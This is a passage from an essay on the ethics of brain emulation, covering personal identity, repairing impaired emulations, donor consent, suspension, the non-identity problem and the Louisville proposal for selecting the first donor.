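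Parfit concludes that the question has no answer in some of the middle cases, and that we could know everything that happened without answering it. He compares answering it to deciding that a group of trees on a hill counts as a copse, which adds no fact about the trees. If he is right, a donor should care less about identity than about how much of their psychology continues, which is a matter of degree.

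Kent thinks later discoveries might change people's minds about identity. Before genetics, someone could reasonably have argued that a man was a child's father if he acted as the father and everyone accepted him as the father. The discovery of DNA's role revealed a further fact that many people now care about. A science of consciousness might reveal a similar fact about identity, though nobody has found one yet.

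Someone can also accept a biological view of personal identity and agree with Parfit that identity is not what matters. According to Gurba's *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (2023), Olson and the philosopher David Shoemaker argue that numerical identity is irrelevant to practical matters such as moral responsibility and concern for one's own future. Gurba disagrees, holding that any account of identity over time has ethical implications.

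### Three repaired donors

The table applies these views to three emulations. It assumes that each emulation has a mind and that nobody has made a second copy.

| Donor and repair | Bodily or biological view | Psychological continuity, accepting a scan as a cause | What matters, for Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild depression, one setting changed | Not the donor | The donor | Nearly all of it survives |
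| Advanced dementia, large areas rebuilt | Not the donor | Doubtful | Little survives |
| Gaps filled largely from other people's brains | Not the donor | No clear answer, or not the donor | Depends on which parts are the donor's |

The donor with mild depression is the easiest case. Her repaired emulation would keep her memories, friendships and plans, and would think about them in a better mood. Antidepressants might have changed her as much during her life, and nobody would have thought she had died and been replaced.

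If the donor had advanced dementia, the builders would have to decide which version of the donor to aim for. A faithful copy would resemble the patient at 85. A successful repair might produce someone more like the donor at 60, with clear speech and quick reasoning, but it could not restore memories the disease had destroyed. Someone who believes in psychological continuity might say that, even before the scan, the patient had too little psychological connection to the healthy adult to be the same person. On a biological view, the donor survived the years of illness, because the patient at 85 was the same animal as the healthy adult at 60.

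Families may give moral character more weight than memory when they judge whether an emulation is still the donor. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols published a survey of 248 relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases. The relatives were most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person when moral traits such as honesty and compassion had changed. Memory loss had no measurable effect on this judgement. A family might therefore accept an emulation as the donor if it had the donor's kindness but few of the donor's memories. Relatives' judgements of identity need not match any of the philosophical views.

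An emulation filled in largely from other people's brains would be somewhere in the middle of Parfit's Combined Spectrum, with strangers taking the place of Greta Garbo in his example. *Parfit on theories of personal identity*, a set of lecture notes, describes a related Psychological Spectrum that runs from replacing one or two of a person's memories with Napoleon's to replacing them all. Filling gaps with other donors' memories would move an emulation along this second spectrum.

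The share of neurons replaced is a poor measure of how far a repaired emulation has departed from the donor. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, holds about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, but people with severe damage to it usually keep their memories and much of their character. Most of the neurons in an emulation with a stranger's cerebellum would be someone else's, yet it could still remember the donor's life, though it might be clumsy at first. A much smaller replacement in the temporal lobes might remove far more of what the donor's family would recognise. An emulation that got most of its memories and character from other people would be close to a composite emulation. It might still believe it was the donor, but Parfit points out that any replica would believe this, whether or not it was true.

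### Personality change after deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation already lets doctors change something like a general setting in a living brain. Surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a small region, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. Doctors can later adjust the pulses or switch them off.

Some patients change in ways that nobody intended. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who came to love Johnny Cash's music after his treatment began. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to the music he had liked before. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported on 29 people with Parkinson's disease whose movement had improved greatly after surgery. Many had new difficulties in their marriages or at work, and some said they no longer felt like themselves.

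Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued in 2018 that a large ethical literature on personality change rested on very little evidence. Parkinson's disease can itself alter personality, and so can the drugs for it, which doctors often reduce after surgery. A patient who has been ill for years may also find it hard to adjust to being well. The Johnny Cash case is stronger evidence that stimulation caused the change, because the change came and went with the current, but it is a single case.

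All these patients remained numerically the same people on any of the three views. The dispute is about changes in their qualities. Treating mild depression in an emulation raises the same worry, because it hardly puts the donor's survival in question but might change her humour, caution or taste in music along with her mood.

Sometimes one setting controls both the symptom and something the patient values. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man of 62 whose stimulator let him move but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. With it off, his mind was clear but he was bedridden. His doctors could not find a setting that avoided both problems. While the stimulator was off, he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. An emulation's builders could try many more settings, and might find one that restored movement without causing mania. If the same circuits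 produced both, they would face the same choice between movement and a stable mood as the doctors did.

### Where treatment ends and redesign begins

The first reason to repair an emulation is to relieve suffering. An emulation with severe depression or constant seizures would have a bad life, possibly a very long one, and would not benefit from having the donor's illness copied accurately. Most donors would have wanted treatment while they were alive, so it would be odd to withhold it from their emulations for the sake of fidelity.

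Treatment can bring people closer to what they see as their real selves. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes Tess, who had been unhappy for most of her life and became confident and sociable on Prozac. When she stopped taking it and her old mood began to return, she told him she was not herself, although anyone who knew only her medical history would have called the unhappy Tess the original.

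Disability activists and scholars object that other people often decide what needs repair. In *Don't Mourn for Us* (1993), the autistic activist Jim Sinclair argues that autism colours every perception, thought and emotion, so there is no normal child trapped inside it, and parents who wish their child were not autistic are wishing for a different child. By the same argument, editing autism out of an emulation would produce somebody else with the donor's memories rather than free the donor from a condition.

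Outsiders also tend to underestimate how good a disabled person's life is. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found in 1999 that more than half of the people with serious, lasting disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Builders who trusted their own impressions might therefore repair things that the donor did not regard as faults. Editing a template would remove the trait from every future copy, even where changing the emulation's surroundings would have been enough.

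The critique is strongest for lifelong conditions that shape how someone perceives and values things. It is much weaker for a stroke, or for dementia that begins at 75, because the illness damaged a character the donor already had. It also allows builders to remove some parts of a condition. Many autistic people, for example, have epilepsy and would be glad to lose the seizures. The results on general settings give some reason to doubt that builders could remove the seizures without affecting anything else.

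The donor's own past can help separate treatment from redesign. If a woman was content until she became depressed at 50, returning her emulation to her earlier mood is treatment. Making it more cheerful than she ever was would need some other justification. This test fails for people like Tess, who have no happy period to return to. Builders would have to ask whether such a donor regarded her low mood as an affliction or as part of who she was, and she might not have been sure.

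Whether an edit is repair or redesign also depends on its purpose. If an employer raised an emulation's mood so that it would tolerate sixteen-hour days, that would be redesign, even if a doctor would have chosen the same setting to treat depression.

Redesign is not always wrong. Linssen and Koene note that some people would consider "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre, unethical, while others might defend it as part of a right to mental self-determination. Wireheading could end an emulation's depression very quickly, but it might also leave the emulation with little reason to want anything else. Calling that a repair would hide how much the emulation had changed. Deciding who may authorise a repair or a redesign is harder when the illness affects the emulation's judgement.

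Small edits can also add up. An operator might reduce an emulation's anxiety a little each year, and each adjustment could look like ordinary treatment. After thirty years, the emulation of a cautious person might be reckless. Builders could guard against this by keeping the unedited scan and comparing each new version with that scan, the previous version, and records of the donor's life.

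## Consent, and what is owed to an impaired emulation

A donor has to agree to the scan long before anyone has to authorise a repair. The scan destroys the donor's brain, and the emulation lives with the result, so the donor is also deciding for the emulation.

### What valid consent requires

In medicine, consent is valid if the person has the relevant facts, understands them, decides freely and has the capacity to decide. In 1988 Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso divided capacity into four abilities: communicating a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating how they apply to oneself, and reasoning about the options. Capacity depends on the decision, so someone with mild dementia may be able to choose who looks after her money but not to weigh the risks of a complicated operation.

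A donor would lack many of the relevant facts. Doctors could explain that the scan destroys the brain, but not whether the emulation would run, feel anything, or be the donor. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, based on an interview with Anders Sandberg, likens a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success.

People can accept unknown risks if they know the risks are unknown, as volunteers do in the first human trials of a drug. But hope easily distorts their understanding. In 1982 Appelbaum and colleagues described a "therapeutic misconception", in which participants believe a study is meant to treat them. In 460 early cancer trials reviewed by Elizabeth Horstmann and colleagues in 2005, tumours shrank in about 11 per cent of participants, and toxic effects killed about 0.5 per cent. A destructive scan would kill every living volunteer, and its success rate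 is unknown.

Illness can affect judgement too. In 1995 Grisso and Appelbaum reported tests of how well hospital patients could make decisions about treatment. About half of those with schizophrenia and a quarter of those with depression did badly on at least one measure, compared with about an eighth of those with heart disease. A diagnosis is therefore a reason to assess a donor's capacity, but it doesn't prove that the donor lacks it. Capacity is especially hard to assess in depression, because a depressed donor might describe the procedure perfectly and still believe, only because of the depression, that the coming months will bring nothing worthwhile.

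Dementia makes the timing difficult. A donor with Alzheimer's disease is most able to consent soon after the diagnosis, when they also have the most good life left to lose.

### Dying volunteers

Early donors will probably be dying people, since nobody may lawfully kill a healthy person for a scan. The main argument for accepting them is that they give up less life. Suppose a donor expects a successful emulation to have fifty good years and values each as much as a year of their own life. Six months is 1 per cent of fifty years, so for a patient with six months to live, any chance of success above 1 per cent would be worth taking. A healthy person with forty years left would need a chance above 80 per cent.

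This calculation leaves out emulations that suffer. Suppose a failed scan could also produce fifty years that are as bad as the good years are good. For a patient with six months to live, the scan is then worthwhile only if the chance of the good outcome exceeds the chance of the bad one by more than 1 percentage point. A patient who faced a 2 per cent chance of success and a 3 per cent chance of prolonged suffering should refuse. Dying patients therefore do have something to lose if the emulation is their own future, and if it isn't, they are imposing the risk on someone else.

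Opponents of using dying volunteers also worry about pressure. A patient may feel like a burden, may need money for the family, or may hear about emulation only from a company that wants the brain. Organ donation raises a similar conflict, and Canadian guidance requires patients to decide on an assisted death before they decide to donate. The two decisions are harder to separate with emulation, because the hope of waking up as an emulation may be the patient's reason for choosing to die.

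Builders could accept only people who had already chosen an assisted death for other reasons. This would turn away some competent patients who wanted the scan, but it would prevent the offer of a scan from causing anyone's death. The worry about pressure supports a rule like this more than a ban, since many dying people are able to decide. If technicians scanned only people who had died naturally, consent would be more like consent to organ donation. The tissue would usually be worse, though, and the emulation would still have to live with the result.

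### Earlier wishes and present interests

People sometimes leave instructions for a time when they can no longer decide for themselves. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagree about whether to follow those instructions when they conflict with what seems good for the patient now.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted much the same picture day after day and opened her mystery novels at random pages, and the medical student who described her thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that Margo, while competent, had asked doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which they could easily cure.

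Dworkin would let Margo die. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole go well. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form or revise views about her critical interests. He argues that her earlier views still count, because autonomy means shaping a whole life by one's own values, and that her critical interests can outweigh her present pleasures.

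Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take life as it comes, without trying to give it an overall shape. She added that people who sign advance directives may know little about dementia, and that those who become incompetent lose the chance to change their minds. She would have doctors protect the patient in front of them, who can suffer or enjoy herself. In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned an assumption behind Dworkin's argument, observing that many people with Alzheimer's disease still value things, such as helping others, even when they cannot plan how to act on those values.

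Dutch courts have faced a case of this kind. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with dementia who had earlier asked for euthanasia in writing. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she stirred during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may act on such a written request.

Suppose a woman of 70 leaves an instruction to scan her brain destructively once she stops recognising her children. At 74 she no longer recognises them, but she enjoys her days and pulls away from the needle. Dworkin's argument favours the scan and Dresser's opposes it. The scan would also serve her original purpose badly, because it would end a contented life and produce an emulation that did not recognise her children either. Scanning her earlier, while she could still consent, would avoid the dispute,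 but she would lose some good years.

The same conflict could arise after the scan. A donor might write, "Delete my emulation if it has dementia," and the emulation might have dementia but be as cheerful as Margo. Dworkin's argument depends on Margo being the person who signed the document. On a biological view of identity, the emulation was never the donor, and on a psychological view, severe dementia might leave too little connection between the two. The donor's instruction therefore has less authority over a contented emulation than over the donor's own body. It is still good evidence of other things, such as whether the donor would have wanted a particular repair.

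### Consenting for the emulation and its copies

If the emulation is the same person as the donor, agreeing to the scan is like agreeing to any risky treatment. If the emulation is a different person, the donor is more like a parent, who may decide a great deal for a child but may not sign away the child's later right to object.

An emulation would remember giving consent and would wake with the donor's values, so it would probably accept what the donor had accepted. But it might change its mind, because it would know things the donor could not have known, such as how it feels to have lost a body or the ability to speak. Medical researchers let volunteers withdraw from a study at any time, and an emulation would need the same right. An impaired emulation might be unable to use that right, so somebody independent of the builders would have to watch for signs of distress or refusal.

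Copying makes the donor's agreement harder to interpret. Sandberg asks, in Live Science, whether a contract binds both copies when one party has been duplicated, and whether every copy would be guilty of what the original did before copying. He also describes an emulation that volunteers for a painful or lethal experiment, expecting operators to delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. The emulation that agrees may be the backup, which feels none of the pain, while the copy that undergoes the experiment only remembers agreeing.

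"Lena", a short story qntm published online in 2021, illustrates how a person's agreement to be scanned might lead to uses they never agreed to. It is written as an encyclopedia entry about the first working scan of a human brain, made in 2031 from a young neurology researcher named Miguel Acevedo. He survives the scan and at first controls how others use it. Then people share it without his permission, and American courts rule that he cannot stop them. The scan becomes a standard image that laboratories and companies run for experiments and routine work, and its copies together live through more than 150 billion years.

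The scan is popular partly because Acevedo agreed to it in 2031, before anyone knew what would happen to emulations. His copies are easy to use because they share his ignorance. Each wakes up cheerful and expects to take part in an experiment planned for shortly after the scan, whereas copies of later donors, who know more, tend to wake up in terror. The title refers to a 1972 *Playboy* photograph of the model Lena Forsén, which engineers used for decades to test image-processing software.

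The court rulings in the story are fictional, but they have a real parallel. John Moore's doctor developed a valuable cell line from Moore's spleen. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California held that Moore did not own the cells once they had left his body, but that he could sue the doctor for failing to disclose his research and financial interests. The case concerned cells, which have no interests of their own, so a court that applied the same reasoning to a scan would protect the donor's right to information but give the emulation no protection.

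Repair needs consent as well. An emulation with the capacity to consent could decide for itself. For one without it, a representative would have to consider the donor's earlier wishes, the emulation's present reactions and its likely future. Builders might be able to restore an emulation's judgement long enough to ask it. The Dutch Parkinson's patient whose stimulator made him manic chose his treatment while the stimulator was off and his mind was clear.

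Builders should be wary of asking for an emulation's consent to a permanent change only after making it. Bradley and Saad object to relying on an AI system's consent if deception or brainwashing produced it. By the same reasoning, an emulation's approval of a repair is weak evidence if the repair also made the emulation more agreeable.

### Treating an emulation as its original

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his advice to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system". If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. According to Live Science, Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. He therefore suggests giving emulated animals virtual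 painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the model.

The reasoning is that caring for a program that feels nothing wastes money, while experimenting on a mind because it looks like a program could be torture. The waste still matters, because the same money could help people who certainly do suffer. Sandberg's assumption is best treated as a starting point that evidence could overturn. He thinks philosophers may get useful evidence only when a human emulation can answer questions about whether it is conscious and in pain.

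An impaired emulation might be unable to answer, but if its donor could speak, Sandberg advises assuming that it may still understand and feel. Some medical evidence supports this caution. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 241 people with brain injuries who showed no visible response to commands. Brain recordings showed that about a quarter were following instructions to imagine an action. An emulation built with bad rules for movement could likewise be aware but motionless.

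Sandberg also applies the analogy to switching an emulation off. He expects that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations that people have a duty to look after. BioEdge quotes him as saying that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a biological human, it is wrong to do so to an emulation in the same condition. He recognises that this could leave builders with many "patients" who use a lot of resources, have no realistic prospect of a cure and do nothing to improve the technology.

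Under the comparison with medicine, switching off an emulation is sometimes permissible. In 1993 Britain's highest court allowed doctors to stop feeding Tony Bland, who had been in a vegetative state for more than three years. Doctors may also stop treatment that a patient has refused. But they may not end the life of a contented person with amnesia to save money on care, and Sandberg's principle gives that person's emulation the same protection.

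Builders could plan for the cost of running an emulation indefinitely. If hardware cost $10,000 a year and investments earned 3 per cent after inflation, they would need to invest about $333,000 for each emulation. A project that expected a hundred failures would need about $33 million in reserve before it began.

Someone would have to hold the builders to such promises. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) discusses how conscious emulations would probably be vulnerable. An impaired emulation would be among the most vulnerable, since it would depend on whoever owned the hardware and might not be able to complain. Gizmodo's coverage of a talk by Sandberg includes a warning that artificial minds with deficits would experience those deficits and have no representatives on any ethics committee.

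### Suspension

Operators could also stop an emulation and store its state, which would end its experience without destroying the emulation. Sandberg told Live Science that it is uncertain whether builders may store damaged emulations while they try to make a better version. The nearest medical practice is probably deep sedation, in which doctors keep a dying patient unconscious because nothing else relieves the suffering. Unlike a sedated patient, who goes on dying, a stored emulation would not change.

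Suspending an emulation in constant terror would be a form of care if people were working on the fault and intended to restart the emulation. It would notice no delay, even if the work took decades. Suspending a forgetful but contented emulation would harm it, because it would lose time with people it liked and might wake to find them dead. High running costs would explain the suspension but not make it good for the emulation.

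If nobody plans to look for a treatment, suspension only postpones the decision about deletion. An emulation that nobody ever restarts is no better off than a deleted one. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. This would help a contented emulation, but it would subject a terrified one to regular episodes of terror. A terrified emulation would be better off with a right to regular review, in which an independent reviewer could check whether a treatment had become available and restart the emulation only if it had.

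Long storage is also risky. If the chance of losing the file through bankruptcy, neglect or damage were 2 per cent a year, its chance of surviving fifty years would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. In the 1970s, cryonically preserved bodies stored in a vault in Chatsworth, California, thawed after the organisation responsible ran short of money.

Correcting the software and running the donor's original scan again might not cure a damaged emulation. Little would be lost if builders had stopped the damaged emulation after a few seconds, but if it had lived for ten years and made friends, the new emulation would have none of those memories. To treat the damaged emulation, builders would have to repair its current state.

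### Whether making an impaired emulation wrongs it

Suppose builders emulate a man with moderate dementia, and the emulation is often confused but has a life worth living. Someone objects on its behalf that the builders should have waited for a healthier brain. The builders reply that if they had waited, this emulation would never have existed.

Their reply is a version of the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. He describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child now and so gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Her decision therefore seems not to be worse for the child she has. The builders' argument has the same form:

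1. Builders wrong an emulation only if they make it worse off than it would otherwise have been.
2. If they had waited for a healthier brain, they would have made a different emulation.
3. This emulation's life is worth living, so it is not worse off than if it had never existed.
4. Therefore the builders did not wrong it.

The second premise is plausible if the healthier brain belongs to someone else. It is much weaker if the impairment comes from model error, because the builders could have waited, corrected the software and used the same scan. On a psychological view of identity, that emulation would have been the same person in better condition, so the impaired emulation is worse off than it could have been. The same goes for damage from careless preservation. Even if the impairment comes from the donor's illness, the premise may not hold if the builders could have scanned the same donor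 before dementia began. The problem arises mainly when the only alternatives were other donors, or when the condition had shaped the donor since birth.

Philosophers have several replies to the remaining cases. Parfit suggested that when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. This gives builders a reason to choose the healthier donor, but it doesn't explain how they wrong the emulation they make. It also covers only choices between equal numbers of people, and builders could make as many emulations as they could afford.

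Seana Shiffrin rejected the first premise in 1999. In her example, a wealthy man drops gold bars from a plane onto an island whose inhabitants he cannot otherwise reach. One bar breaks an islander's arm, but the islander is glad to have the gold. Shiffrin argues that the wealthy man still wrongs him, because without consent people may harm someone to prevent a greater harm, such as by breaking their arm to pull them from a burning car, but not merely to provide a benefit. Creating an emulation that continued the brain donor's life would resemble the rescue, since the donor would otherwise have died. If the emulation is instead a new person, there was nobody to rescue, so creating it with serious suffering is closer to dropping the gold.

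Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence of OpenMind, the fictional company that builds Emma. OpenMind might claim that Emma's life is good for her overall, and that the only realistic alternative was not to create her. It might also add pleasure to her life to outweigh the harm. Bradley and Saad reply that companies probably would not pay for this, just as many shoppers choose cheaper meat over meat from animals that lived well. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that supporting a colleague's pay rise would not justify punching her in the nose. Pleasure for a later Emma would also do nothing for the earlier ones that suffered. In a footnote, Bradley and Saad add that someone can do wrong without causing harm, for instance by taking undue moral risks that happen to turn out well.

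In 2014 the philosopher David Boonin accepted the unwelcome conclusion that a choice like the girl's does not wrong the child, arguing that every principle that would condemn it has worse implications in other cases. Some disability scholars worry instead that calling it wrong to create impaired people implies that the world would be better without them.

Shiffrin's reply seems strongest where the emulation suffers, and weak where it is only forgetful or slow. None of the replies affects what builders owe the emulation once it exists. Parents must care for a child whether or not they should have had it, and builders likewise have the same duties to an emulation whether or not they were right to create it.

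### Trial and error with impaired minds

Builders are unlikely to get a human emulation right on the first attempt. Carboncopies, an emulation foundation, lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the ethical issues in developing working ones. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) argues for a principle of avoiding artificial suffering, reasoning that many kinds of suitable hardware could realise a mind's functional properties.

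Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma as it shapes her to serve human values. Several, such as deception and surveillance, concern controlling a capable mind. Four bear directly on impaired minds, as does a final challenge about harms nobody has thought of.

| Challenge | How trial and error raises it | What earlier tests could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful creation | Builders foresee impaired minds and make them for purposes other than those minds' good | Reduce the number, but not change the purpose |
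| Wrongful destruction | Builders delete failed versions | Reduce the number of failures |
| Wrongful infliction of suffering | Failed versions may be confused, afraid or in pain | Remove faults that also occur in animals |
| Wrongful stunting | Builders limit abilities for safety or convenience | Very little, because the limit is deliberate |
| Unknown harms | A strange mind may suffer in ways that humans cannot imagine | Very little |

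Deleting Emma's early versions is hard to excuse as self-defence, because they are too incoherent to threaten anyone. Bradley and Saad think OpenMind's best defence is that these versions are better off destroyed than continuing to suffer. But to use that defence, OpenMind would have to admit that it has already made them suffer.

How often such wrongs occur depends on how much builders learn beforehand. If each new human version had a 10 per cent chance of working without serious faults, independently of the others, builders would make an average of nine impaired emulations before their first success. With a 50 per cent chance, they would make an average of one. With a 90 per cent chance, one project in ten would make any impaired emulations before succeeding.

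Animal tests could improve those odds. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* reports that Sandberg expects the first attempts to use animals with well-understood nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, before moving on to vertebrates. These tests could reveal errors in tracing, in software timing and in the conversion rules that humans share with other species, but they would reveal little about language or a donor's memories of a career. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind emulates animals first and still needs the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error with Emma. If Sandberg's principle is right, the tests could also harm the emulated animals, for example by leaving a monkey with constant seizures.

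Builders could also run a model of a small piece of human cortex and compare it with recordings from tissue that surgeons had removed. A piece that small probably feels nothing, though there is no accepted theory of how large it would have to be to feel something. These tests could reveal neurons that fire too readily or synapses that change too fast. But a disturbance of mood or memory that depends on many regions might appear only in the whole brain.

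The first runs of a whole emulation could imitate deep sleep or anaesthesia, when people normally experience little or nothing. Builders could look for seizures and other abnormal activity then and, if they found any, stop before waking the emulation. Keeping each run to a few seconds would limit the harm if the emulation turned out to be awake. But builders would have to wake it to learn whether it recognised its family or wanted to go on living.

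## Proposals for choosing the donor

Even after running every test they could, builders would still have to decide whose brain to scan first. Few people have written about that decision, and Zanichelli and colleagues left ethics and the preservation of personality out of their technical survey. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, made the most detailed proposal in *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018). It covers whom to look for, how to find them and whom to turn away.

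### The Louisville proposal

Feygin and colleagues assume that an emulation would begin with its donor's exact personality, memories and values. They liken choosing the donor to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have", because they expect the emulation to become superintelligent.

They look to other important selections for a procedure. They reject a popular election but take the idea of a long training period from NASA's early astronaut programmes. NASA accepted volunteers aged 34 or under who had flown high-performance aircraft and studied science or engineering, then gave them a year of instruction with about 570 hours of classes. Training would let researchers get to know the possible donors and give them time to withdraw.

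The Human Genome Project barred laboratory staff from giving DNA, because they might have felt pressure to volunteer. Feygin and colleagues would bar the emulation team for the same reason. The genome project also recruited enough donors to keep each one anonymous, but an emulation that remembered its donor's life would make anonymity impossible. Feygin and colleagues also borrow three practices from trials of animal-to-human transplants: strict screening, lifelong monitoring and the use of several teams with different approaches.

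| Criterion | What they look for | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 21 to 65 | Old enough to decide maturely, young enough to be mentally sharp (65 is the limit for airline pilots) |
| Disposition | Friendly, charitable, averse to conflict, hopeful about humanity | The emulation should treat people well |
| Values | Achievement, self-direction, new experiences, justice and kindness, with little interest in power or tradition | The first three tend to go with satisfaction in life, and the next two should make the emulation fair and honest |
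| Intelligence | Skill at finding good problems and at understanding oneself and others | Software could more easily supply spatial and mathematical skills |
| Expertise | Experience in AI research | The first emulation's most important job would be to develop safeguards |

Selection would have three stages. The team would first advertise as widely as possible and collect each applicant's age, background, medical history and a short essay. Those who passed would take tests of personality, values and intelligence, made "a bit long and tedious" to deter half-hearted applicants. A small group would then live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, learning useful skills while the researchers observed their behavior.

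Feygin and colleagues would exclude anyone who has had a stroke or significant brain injury, or who has dementia or another degenerative brain disease. They would also exclude people with diagnoses such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, and antisocial, narcissistic or borderline personality disorder, and anyone convicted of a violent crime. Members of the research team and their immediate relatives could not apply.

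### Would the first emulation become superintelligent?

Feygin and colleagues call this inevitable, partly because they expect an emulation to have a perfect memory and think far faster than people do. But they define an emulation as a one-to-one copy of the brain, and such a copy would forget things as often as the donor did. Its speed would depend on the hardware, and the first emulation could well be slower than a person, as the Fudan simulation was.

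Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a tangled program that is hard to improve one part at a time. She still expects rapid change from copying emulations and running them fast. If a project were four years ahead of its rivals and ran its emulations a thousand times faster than people, the emulations would have 4,000 years of working time before the rivals caught up. On her account, a large, fast workforce would be dangerous even if no emulation redesigned itself.

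Other kinds of AI may also arrive first. Bradley and Saad describe progress towards detailed human emulation as modest compared with progress in deep learning, and think such emulations may be decades away, if possible at all. Asimov Press likewise puts the first human brain on a computer a few decades away. If AI systems were already more capable than people by then, the first emulation would not be the most powerful mind, whoever the donor was.

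A good donor would not be enough to make an emulation safe. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open development looks safer if the computers running emulations are secure, but may be more dangerous if those computers are not. Someone who stole the emulation of a kind person could edit it or threaten it. Feygin and colleagues soften their position slightly in their conclusion, reporting that many scientists think people could understand and limit an emulation's power.

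If Hanson is right that copies of a few donors could fill most jobs, much of the same caution in choosing a donor is justified even if no copy ever becomes superintelligent.

### Predicting a donor's conduct

The second stage relies on tests, and psychologists have studied at length how well tests predict ordinary work. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of research on hiring. They found an average correlation with later job performance of about 0.42 for interviews in which every applicant answers the same questions, and about 0.19 for tests of conscientiousness. Squaring these figures shows that the interviews account for about 18 per cent of the differences in performance between workers, and the tests for about 4 per cent. Applicants also tend to present themselves as more conscientious and emotionally stable than other people do, and someone who badly wanted to be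 uploaded would have a strong motive to do the same.

Power seems to weaken the predictions further. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and colleagues had volunteers lead groups in a game for real money, in which leaders could pay themselves more by reducing the group's total. More honest people behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them. These leaders controlled only a few other people's winnings, so the study can't show what anyone would do with the power of a superintelligence. But it gives a reason to doubt that a good score beforehand would be enough to predict how a donor would use power.

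Researchers tested isolation more realistically in 2010 and 2011, when six carefully screened men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues reported that one of them had symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks, while two others showed no sign of distress or disturbed behaviour. Screening had produced a crew who finished the mission but did not all cope equally well. An emulation might be isolated in stranger ways, with no body and no set date for the isolation to end.

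Feygin and colleagues hope that researchers who lived with the applicants would see them as they naturally are. Months of observation would probably show more than a questionnaire, but the applicants would know that the researchers were judging them. Former colleagues, neighbours and spouses could describe how an applicant behaved when nothing was at stake.

Testing an emulation would give the best evidence about it. Operators could use staged tests like those Shulman proposed to see how it responded to power or loneliness before it faced either for real. They would often have to deceive it, though, which Bradley and Saad count among the wrongs done to Emma. The tests would also come too late to help choose the first donor, whose brain the scan would already have destroyed.

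### The exclusion rules

Feygin and colleagues exclude some people because their brains are damaged and others because they might be dangerous. There is a fairly strong case for excluding people with dementia if builders want a capable emulation that can learn. A stroke is a less reliable reason to exclude someone, because its effects can range from loss of speech to nothing the person notices.

Psychiatric diagnoses are a poor guide to danger. In a 2010 study by Seena Fazel and colleagues, about 8 per cent of 3,743 Swedish patients with bipolar disorder later committed a violent crime, compared with 3.5 per cent of a general population group. Most of the difference came from patients who also misused alcohol or drugs. Banning donors with bipolar disorder to prevent violence would therefore reject more than ten people who would not commit a violent crime for each one who would. Antisocial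 personality disorder is an exception, because the diagnosis rests on a pattern of deceit, aggression or law-breaking.

A better argument for turning away some people with bipolar disorder is that their mania or suicidal depression might return in every copy, and each copy would have to live through it. The risk depends on how severe the donor's episodes have been and whether treatment works. Builders can't learn this from the diagnosis alone, but they could ask about it directly. They would also have to examine people without a diagnosis, since many people with serious symptoms never see a psychiatrist.

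In their conclusion, Feygin and colleagues go further and ask for a donor without any mental disorder. By age 45, only 14 per cent of the Dunedin cohort would still have qualified.

The ban on violent offenders has a firmer basis, because past conduct is some evidence of future conduct, but that evidence weakens with time. Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura found in 2009 that people arrested for robbery at 18 who were not arrested again for about eight years were then no more likely to be arrested than others their age. A permanent ban might still be sensible if there were many other candidates and a mistake could affect millions of copies.

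A project could in principle satisfy both the rule against staff and the demand for expertise in AI by choosing an AI researcher who had never worked with it. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that more than 5,000 people work on emulation, even including neighbouring fields, and there are many more AI researchers than that. In practice, the applicant would become less of an outsider during the final stage by living with the team, learning from it and perhaps becoming friends with its members. Feygin and colleagues would ideally upload a whole team of AI safety researchers at once, and those researchers might feel just as much pressure from one another as laboratory staff would.

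Their search for a specialist also fits badly with their open call. They would advertise on billboards and offer a telephone line for applicants who cannot read, but such applicants are unlikely to be experienced AI researchers. They could avoid this problem by treating expertise as a requirement for one particular job, as they do elsewhere in the conclusion, and not requiring it of other donors.

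### If no healthy volunteer may be scanned

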